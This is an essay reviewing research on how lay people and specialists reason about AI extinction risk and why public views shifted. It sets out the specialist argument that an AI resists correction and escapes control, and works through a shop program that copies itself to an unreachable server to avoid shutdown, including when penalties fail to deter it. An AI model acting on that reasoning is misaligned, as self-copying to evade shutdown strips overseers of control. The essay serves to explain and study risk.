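In the specialist literature, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main routes to extinction. In the first, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, for example by using it to design a deadly pathogen. In the second, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears in much the same way.

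Lay people's fear of misuse overlaps with the first route, though they mention scams and propaganda more often than pathogens. Security professionals may share their emphasis on misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* presents a survey on AI and national security in which 72 per cent of respondents put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. A third expected AI to be operating irreversibly beyond human control within ten years.

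The argument for the second route, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, has five steps.

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then couldn't eat.
2. Because of instrumental convergence, an AI has reason to stay in operation, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged.
3. An AI that can improve its own design might rapidly become far more intelligent than people.
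4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists.
5. By then it is too capable for them to regain control.

Lay discussions contain most of these steps, but usually only one or two at a time. The stamp collector illustrates the first step, and the daughter who starts to win every game illustrates the third and fifth. The novelist on Physics Forums doubted the third. A few New York Times readers questioned whether an AI that had got that far could do physical harm. Six of their comments, with 99 upvotes, debated whether it could make a virus without human hands.

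Learned misbehaviour doesn't clearly fit any of the five steps. Readers who wrote that AI learned deception from people were describing imitation, whereas in the specialists' argument an AI deceives because deception helps it reach its goal. Removing every lie from the training data might prevent only the imitated kind.

Specialists also disagree. *Why They Disagree* catalogues the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them AI experts, from 2018 to 2026. Among pessimists about existential risk, the most common mechanism was a superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans (14 arguments by 12 speakers). Optimists most often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. In six arguments, they said that because AI is designed by people and did not evolve as animals did, it lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. The engineer in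 *Fearing AI* had made the same argument in 2022.

Some experts sound much like the readers who blamed companies. Field asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that the pressing problem was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI. Another said people wrongly expected the danger to come from rogue AI rather than from slow damage such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. These answers were selected, so they show that some experts hold such views but not how many.

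### Why a program might protect itself without being conscious

Lay discussions tie the second step of the specialists' argument to consciousness more often than any other step, but a small calculation shows why that step doesn't depend on consciousness. Suppose a shop lets a program set its prices and place its orders, with the goal of making as much money as possible over the next 100 days. The program forecasts earnings of £1,000 a day. From the staff's emails, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that the owner is about to switch it off. It can carry on as usual, or it can spend £1,000 to run a copy of itself on a server elsewhere, where the owner can't reach it.

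carry on as usual: 0.8 × £100,000 = £80,000

make the copy: £100,000 − £1,000 = £99,000

A program that picks the larger number will make the copy. It doesn't have to fear death or dislike the owner. It only needs to include its own shutdown in its predictions, as it would include a power cut or a late delivery. If V is what the program expects to achieve by continuing, p is the chance of a shutdown and c is the cost of preventing one, resistance pays whenever:

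p × V > c

The same inequality applies if the goal is to deliver parcels or answer emails, with V and c measured in parcels or emails. That is why specialists expect the problem with almost any goal.

The inequality also identifies systems that should be safer. A program that answers one question and stops has almost nothing to gain from continuing, so V is tiny. A program that can't rent a server can't make the copy. The owner could also deduct £50,000 from the program's score if it copies itself, but this would deter it only if it estimates the chance that the owner finds the copy at above 38 per cent. Below that, the expected penalty is less than the £19,000 it gains by copying itself.

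This example is simplified, because language models don't usually work through a sum like this. But training that rewards completed tasks can produce similar behaviour, because a model that gives up at every obstacle completes fewer tasks.

Several lay arguments come close to this one. On Physics Forums in 2022, one member imagined an AI smart enough to realise that it needs energy, and another asked whether self-awareness matters at all. The writer of the 2023 escape scenario said explicitly that it didn't require sentience. The four New York Times readers who thought it didn't matter whether AI "really" thinks agreed that consciousness wasn't necessary, but they didn't explain why a machine would resist.

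Other lay accounts do depend on self-awareness. In one, a machine becomes self-aware and resents how people treated it. In another, an engineer reassures people that a computer won't protect itself unless somebody designs a self into it. Both accounts assume that a machine needs a self before it has any reason to avoid being switched off, and they differ only on whether it will get one. Many of the readers who insisted that AI "is not an agent" seem to have made the same assumption.

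This premise may matter less to the wider public than on forums. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey of Americans about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement. Of those who disagreed, 5 per cent wrote that AI couldn't cause harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough, and 8.8 per cent wrote that it would remain under our control. More argued that other problems were more urgent or that AI wasn't a threat yet.

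Many people also don't know what current systems can do. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of American adults could correctly judge AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer could correctly judge its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown.

However, explaining the argument may not alarm people much. In Clearer Thinking's survey, 203 participants read a longer description of each concern, while the other 200 read only one-sentence definitions. In the longer description of superintelligence, an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible would try to prevent anyone from stopping it. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which could be due to chance. But that average covers all 16 concerns, so it doesn't show how people responded to this argument in particular.

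A team at RAND, an American research organisation, left motives out of its analysis of how AI could cause human extinction. One of its members wrote in Scientific American that the team asked whether AI could succeed, but not whether it would try. This approach avoids the dispute about consciousness, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an attempt is.

### Greed and weak government

The calculation about the shop doesn't explain why the owner gave the program so much freedom. Many lay people start with that explanation, blaming greedy companies and inattentive governments. Their complaints answer a serious objection to the specialists' case, though they may look like a change of subject.

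Swoboda and colleagues use the name "checkpoints argument" for the objection that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and expected them to turn the computers off. He later came to see AI as an existential risk, mainly because of misuse. Others have argued that a superintelligence would preserve people because it would need them to supply its energy and chips.

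Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could manipulate people, make money on financial markets and get resources without human help. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it relies heavily on defining superintelligence as something that outdoes people at nearly everything. It also covers only the period after such a machine exists, so it doesn't explain why people would fail to follow Pinker's advice beforehand.

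The New York Times readers who thought money would keep the race going do explain why it would continue. If each company expects a rival to release the system anyway, stopping alone costs it money and may not make anyone safer. A government could change that by stopping all of them, so it matters a great deal whether the government is competent and independent of the companies. Theories about an AI's goals can't settle these causal claims.

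Human motives can also help an AI escape, as in a scenario from *Fearing AI* where nobody sets out to release a dangerous machine. Programmers at a company decide that they work for awful people and secretly ask the company's AI to help them bring down the board. The board ends up bankrupt, and a shell company ends up owning the AI. The programmers' idealism gives way to ordinary greed, and by then the AI is influencing them.

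Greed can't explain everything, though. A well-run charity could give a program the wrong goal as easily as a greedy company could, and would still need a way to correct it. Swoboda and colleagues raise a related problem with what they call the argument from human frailty, which holds that fixing familiar human failings would deal with most of the danger. If every disaster counts as a human failing once somebody traces the decisions back far enough, the claim is true but useless. It is useful only when it is about a particular failing, such as a company cutting safety tests short because a competitor is about to launch.

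The complaint that government is "asleep" also needs to be more precise, since the word doesn't quite fit California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In 2024 he signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. He was concerned that it could burden the state's AI companies, and he also objected that it overlooked the risks of smaller models. Readers who think companies have captured the government could fairly cite his concern for those companies, but a year later he signed a narrower law on the largest models.

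## Possible causes of the change

By 2026, more people named AI as a threat to human survival, and people who complained about its everyday harms increasingly described things that had happened to them. Five explanations are plausible: people learned from using chatbots, they were influenced by experts and the news, incidents and job losses gave them new examples, different people joined the discussion, or the measures changed more than the views did. Several of these could be true at once, and the two changes may have different causes.

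### Using chatbots

People who use chatbots tend to think better of AI than people who don't. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most non-users had a negative opinion of generative AI's abilities and impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive about both. However, only 6.5 per cent of the participants were non-users, and the comparison can't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or whether people who think AI is dangerous avoid using it. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) considers the second possibility, using the British government's tracker survey to examine whether differences in perceived risk go with differences between men's and women's use of generative AI.

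Experiments avoid this problem, because the researchers decide who uses the chatbot. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) gave three office tasks to 1,041 working-age British adults. Participants improved a badly written email, compared two arguments about a universal basic income and answered questions on a difficult text. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Afterwards, 49 per cent of those told not to use it agreed that AI poses a serious threat to humanity. The share was 10 points lower (with a margin of error of about 6 points) among those encouraged to use it. The two groups were about equally likely to expect to lose their jobs to a machine.

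The experiment is good evidence that using ChatGPT made participants less afraid, but they answered the questions immediately afterwards, so the effect may not have lasted. All of them already had ChatGPT accounts, so the experiment didn't test people's first encounter with it.

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that with an experiment in April 2023, when many people had barely tried a chatbot. A short conversation reduced participants' fear of the chatbot itself and of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but not of AI in more abstract or speculative areas. This seems to conflict with the British result, since a threat to humanity is also abstract. But the experiment had only 220 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect.

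Using chatbots may calm people, which could help explain why worry dipped between 2023 and early 2025, as more people tried them. But a calming effect can't explain why more Americans now name AI as a likely cause of extinction. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year and found that their self-reported dependence on AI rose while both their positive and their negative attitudes towards it weakened. Users of r/ChatGPT similarly came to treat AI as an ordinary product.

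Using chatbots may also change which harms people worry about. A single score for concern would not show this. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) uses such a score, combining answers on topics including phone scams, threatened jobs and conscious robots. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) kept the concerns separate when it surveyed staff at a US state's transport department before and after a trial of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. After the trial, fewer people were concerned about accuracy and privacy, and more were concerned about job skills and working practices. Even among staff whose opinion of Copilot held steady or improved, the share choosing one of these work-related concerns rose from 20 to 43 per cent.

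That is the most direct evidence that experience can change what people complain about, though news during the trial may have contributed. The result also differs from Reddit posts, where errors were the most common reason for distrust. Perhaps people post when a chatbot makes a mistake but not on the many days when it doesn't.

A larger study surveyed nearly 5,900 people twice about AI in healthcare (*Changes in public perception of AI in healthcare after exposure to ChatGPT*). According to *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI*, almost three in ten ChatGPT users who had first answered "don't know" later saw benefits, about twice the proportion among non-users. Enthusiasm in the population as a whole fell over the same period. Following the same people is much better than comparing users with non-users once, but participants chose whether to try ChatGPT, and those who did may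 already have been inclined to like it.

If people's reasoning changed mainly because they used chatbots, a forum member's arguments should change soon after that member starts using one, whether in 2022 or 2025, and members who never use one should keep arguing as before.

### Experts and the news

Experts seem to have driven discussion of AI risk on Twitter long before ChatGPT. Neri and Cozman, in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), analysed Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, which became a popular subject after the last quarter of 2014. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk both issued widely reported warnings in that quarter. Neri and Cozman attribute the change to experts' public statements, since no disaster had prompted it.

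Experiments confirm that a warning can change people's answers, at least for a few minutes. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven news items to 50 Americans each and asked them to name three likely causes of human extinction before and after seeing the item. After an item from *The Economist*, 52 per cent had added AI to their list or moved it up. The figure was 48 per cent for items from CNN and CNBC and for Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, and about 30 per cent for an article and a video from Fox News. Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item.

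The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more people. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and *TIME*, compared with 55 and 62 per cent in the two Fox News groups. But the items also differed in content. CNN's featured an AI researcher arguing for a pause, while the Fox News video showed the White House responding to concerns. With 50 people per item, a gap of less than about 19 points between two items could plausibly be due to chance. The study also had no comparison group that read about an unrelated topic, and participants who had just read an article about AI wiping out humanity could guess which answer the researchers were looking for.

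*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk that March. Soares spent 13 minutes presenting the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of the about 180 people who came, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

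The median makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. They were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates both times.

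The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The same pattern would be expected whether newcomers were taking their cue from a confident speaker or hearing a good argument for the first time. Either way, people who already know the arguments have less to learn from another warning, so later warnings should have less effect on a well-read forum than on the general public.

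Experts also wrote about harms other than extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* examined 74 Swedish opinion pieces. Academics were the largest group of authors, and 31 of the pieces were written only by academics. Of all 74 pieces, 31 were mainly about short-term risks and only 11 about long-term ones. None of the computer scientists wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces. Readers who relied entirely on these pieces would have worried more about biased algorithms than about extinction. However, the study covered only what newspapers printed and didn't survey readers' views.

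Warnings from insiders do not fully explain the change, because similar warnings have had very different receptions. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's resignation post of September 2026, which passed 100 million views within days, with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first two days.

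Coxon had stronger support from other experts. The head of Anthropic's alignment science team publicly backed the warning and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The post's 100 million views may include repeat views and views by people who disagreed.

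If forum members follow experts and the news, their arguments should shift within days of a prominent warning, and they should repeat its wording. The shift should be larger among members who trust the source, and it should fade as coverage declines.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics have argued that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. The headlines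 were real ones rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
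| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. In that experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harm from AI was more likely than existential harm, and that AI was more capable of causing it.

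Participants in the experiments read five headlines once, which is very different from three years of news coverage. The experiments also can't show whether discussion of extinction takes up space in newspapers or parliaments that other harms would get. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, admitted he had been wrong about the distraction argument and thought campaigns on the two kinds of risk had benefited from each other. A commenter on the same post objected that the paper's conclusion covers only one direction, and that worry about present harms might still reduce worry about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's public data could be used to check this, because one group in their study read only about immediate harms.

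That opposite direction matters more for forums, where the later evidence is mostly about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such harms also do more to mobilise people. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

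The method forces people to choose, so a message can come last even if it persuades them. Three messages also cover only a little of what could be said on a theme. One unpopular message, in which someone says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. The test was also run before the break-ins and warnings of 2026.

The two studies are compatible, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believe about AI, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured what would move them to sign a petition or contact a politician. Writing a forum comment is also a small action, so people may write about their jobs and their children while their belief in larger dangers stays the same or grows. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, but acknowledge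 that nobody has tested these ideas directly for AI.

### Incidents and lost jobs

Some events have drawn attention that warnings alone did not. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data are volatile, as the researchers note, and a brief rise doesn't show a lasting change of view.

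The break-ins may similarly have prepared the audience for Coxon's warning, which came about seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the one at Hugging Face. Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres. Polls in February and March 2026 found majority opposition to them for the first time, and by September 77 per cent of respondents in one survey were worried about higher electricity rates. This anger could explain why people were more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, but it isn't a reason to expect extinction.

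However, much of the change came before these events. Monmouth had already found more worry about human survival in January 2023, and members of Physics Forums had worked out most of their arguments by spring 2022, drawing on little more than self-driving cars and deepfakes. The tweets that Neri and Cozman studied also show earlier change, in the years after 2014.

Fear of losing work doesn't depend on actual job losses. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of five countries in which 57 per cent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, although American unemployment was only 4.2 per cent at the time. In focus groups, people often talked about respect and being replaceable. Someone can feel replaceable while still employed, so the number of redundancies may be a poor guide to how often people complain about AI at work.

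The effects of incidents are also hard to separate from those of news coverage. The people who discussed the Hugging Face break-in had learned of it from the same outlets that carried the experts' warnings, and hardly any of them had been affected by it.

If incidents shape how people think AI can fail, the failures people describe should resemble those incidents. Comments about dependence should increase after the suicides, and comments about escape should increase after the break-ins. Complaints about lost work should increase first in the occupations that lose it. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll fits this poorly, since more Americans feared people using AI than feared AI agents acting on their own. But without an earlier poll that asked the same question, nobody can tell whether the share who feared the agents had risen.

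### Different people in the discussion

The Harvard survey shows how much an audience's views can depend on who attends. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96 per cent agreed afterwards. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates only about 40 per cent did. Even allowing for the different dates, the gap between this audience and the other two groups was far larger than the change after the talk.

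Reasoning on forums may also have changed because the mix of people posting changed. The first people to use chatbots, who may also have been the first to discuss them, were unusual. When YouGov looked for participants for Haslberger's experiment in spring 2023, only 16 per cent of the 34,211 people it asked had a ChatGPT account. About two-thirds of the participants were men, and nearly four in five had a degree.

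National surveys with representative samples are the best evidence that this was not the only cause. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023. They weighted both samples to match the population on age, gender, language region, education and politics. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, such as granting a loan, diagnosing an illness or releasing a prisoner. Averaged across the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 per cent. The share who wanted humans to decide without any help from AI rose from 18 to 26 per cent.

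In Switzerland, acceptance of AI stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees and fell among those with less education. New arrivals on a forum can't have caused that fall, but less educated newcomers could still have lowered average acceptance on a forum of graduates.

If the change came from new members, their first comments should already argue differently, while members who joined before ChatGPT should argue much as they did before its release.

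### Different measures

The Swiss survey is also good evidence against the idea that only the measures changed, because it used the same questions both times and gave everyone a definition of AI. Its instructions were to think of systems in use today and their obvious further developments, and to disregard Skynet, HAL and the machines of *I, Robot*. Without those instructions, some people might have pictured a killer robot in 2022 and a chatbot in 2023.

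The definition of AI can't have fully determined what people had in mind. Its examples included Alexa and self-driving cars but no chatbots, yet some respondents probably thought of ChatGPT anyway, since by the second survey 96 per cent had heard of it and 45 per cent had tried it. The survey also doesn't cover extinction, but the Existential Risk Observatory has used the same open question and counting rule since December 2022, so the rise it found from 7 to 34 per cent can't come from a change in either.

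The case is much stronger for studies of what people write online, because most of them differ in forum, period, search terms and software. Even when one program scores all the posts, as on LessWrong, new vocabulary can look like new ideas. Small differences in method can affect survey results too. In their June experiment, Hoes and Gilardi used two scales to measure how capable people thought AI was of causing existential harm. The headlines raised the average by 0.25 on the 1-to-5 scale (6 per cent of its length) and by 0.31 on the 1-to-10 scale (3 per cent). The second increase was not significant after the correction.

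If the change comes from how reasoning was measured, it should shrink or disappear when coders apply the same scheme to old and new comments with product names hidden.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test all five explanations by following the same users of one forum for several years. The forum would need a long public archive, such as r/Futurology's, with comments from 2019 or earlier to show any trend that began before ChatGPT. Coders would record every one of the six accounts of failure that appears in each comment, without seeing dates, usernames or product names. A program could do most of the coding if two people checked a sample from every year.

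The first step would be to separate continuing members from everyone else. For any account of failure, such as learned misbehaviour, its share of all comments in a given year is:

overall share = w × S + (1 − w) × O

Here w is the proportion of comments that continuing members write, S is the share of their comments that contain the account, and O is the same share for everyone else. In a hypothetical forum, continuing members wrote half the comments in 2021 and mentioned learned misbehaviour in 10 per cent of them, while others mentioned it in 6 per cent, so the overall share was 8 per cent. By 2026 continuing members wrote a quarter of the comments and mentioned it in 14 per cent, while others mentioned it in 20 per cent, so the overall share was 18.5 per cent. If continuing members had stayed at 10 per cent, the overall share would still have reached 17.5 per cent. Their 4-point rise therefore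 accounts for only 1 of the 10.5 points by which the overall share rose.

The researchers would ask continuing members when they first used a chatbot and where they get their news. Some members will have started in December 2022 and others years later, so the effects of use should appear at different times for different people, whereas a warning or an incident reaches everyone at about the same time. To separate the effects of warnings from those of incidents, the researchers could compare the weeks after a warning that followed no particular incident, such as the pause letter, with the weeks after an incident that drew little comment from experts. They would have few such events to compare, and they could not separate the two effects completely.

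A study of people who stayed on a forum for seven years would have an unusual sample, and those who change their minds may be the ones who leave. Some members would have deleted their accounts, and chatbots would have written some of the recent comments. But one person could run a pilot in a few days by coding everything that the continuing members of the Physics Forums thread *Fearing AI* wrote there.
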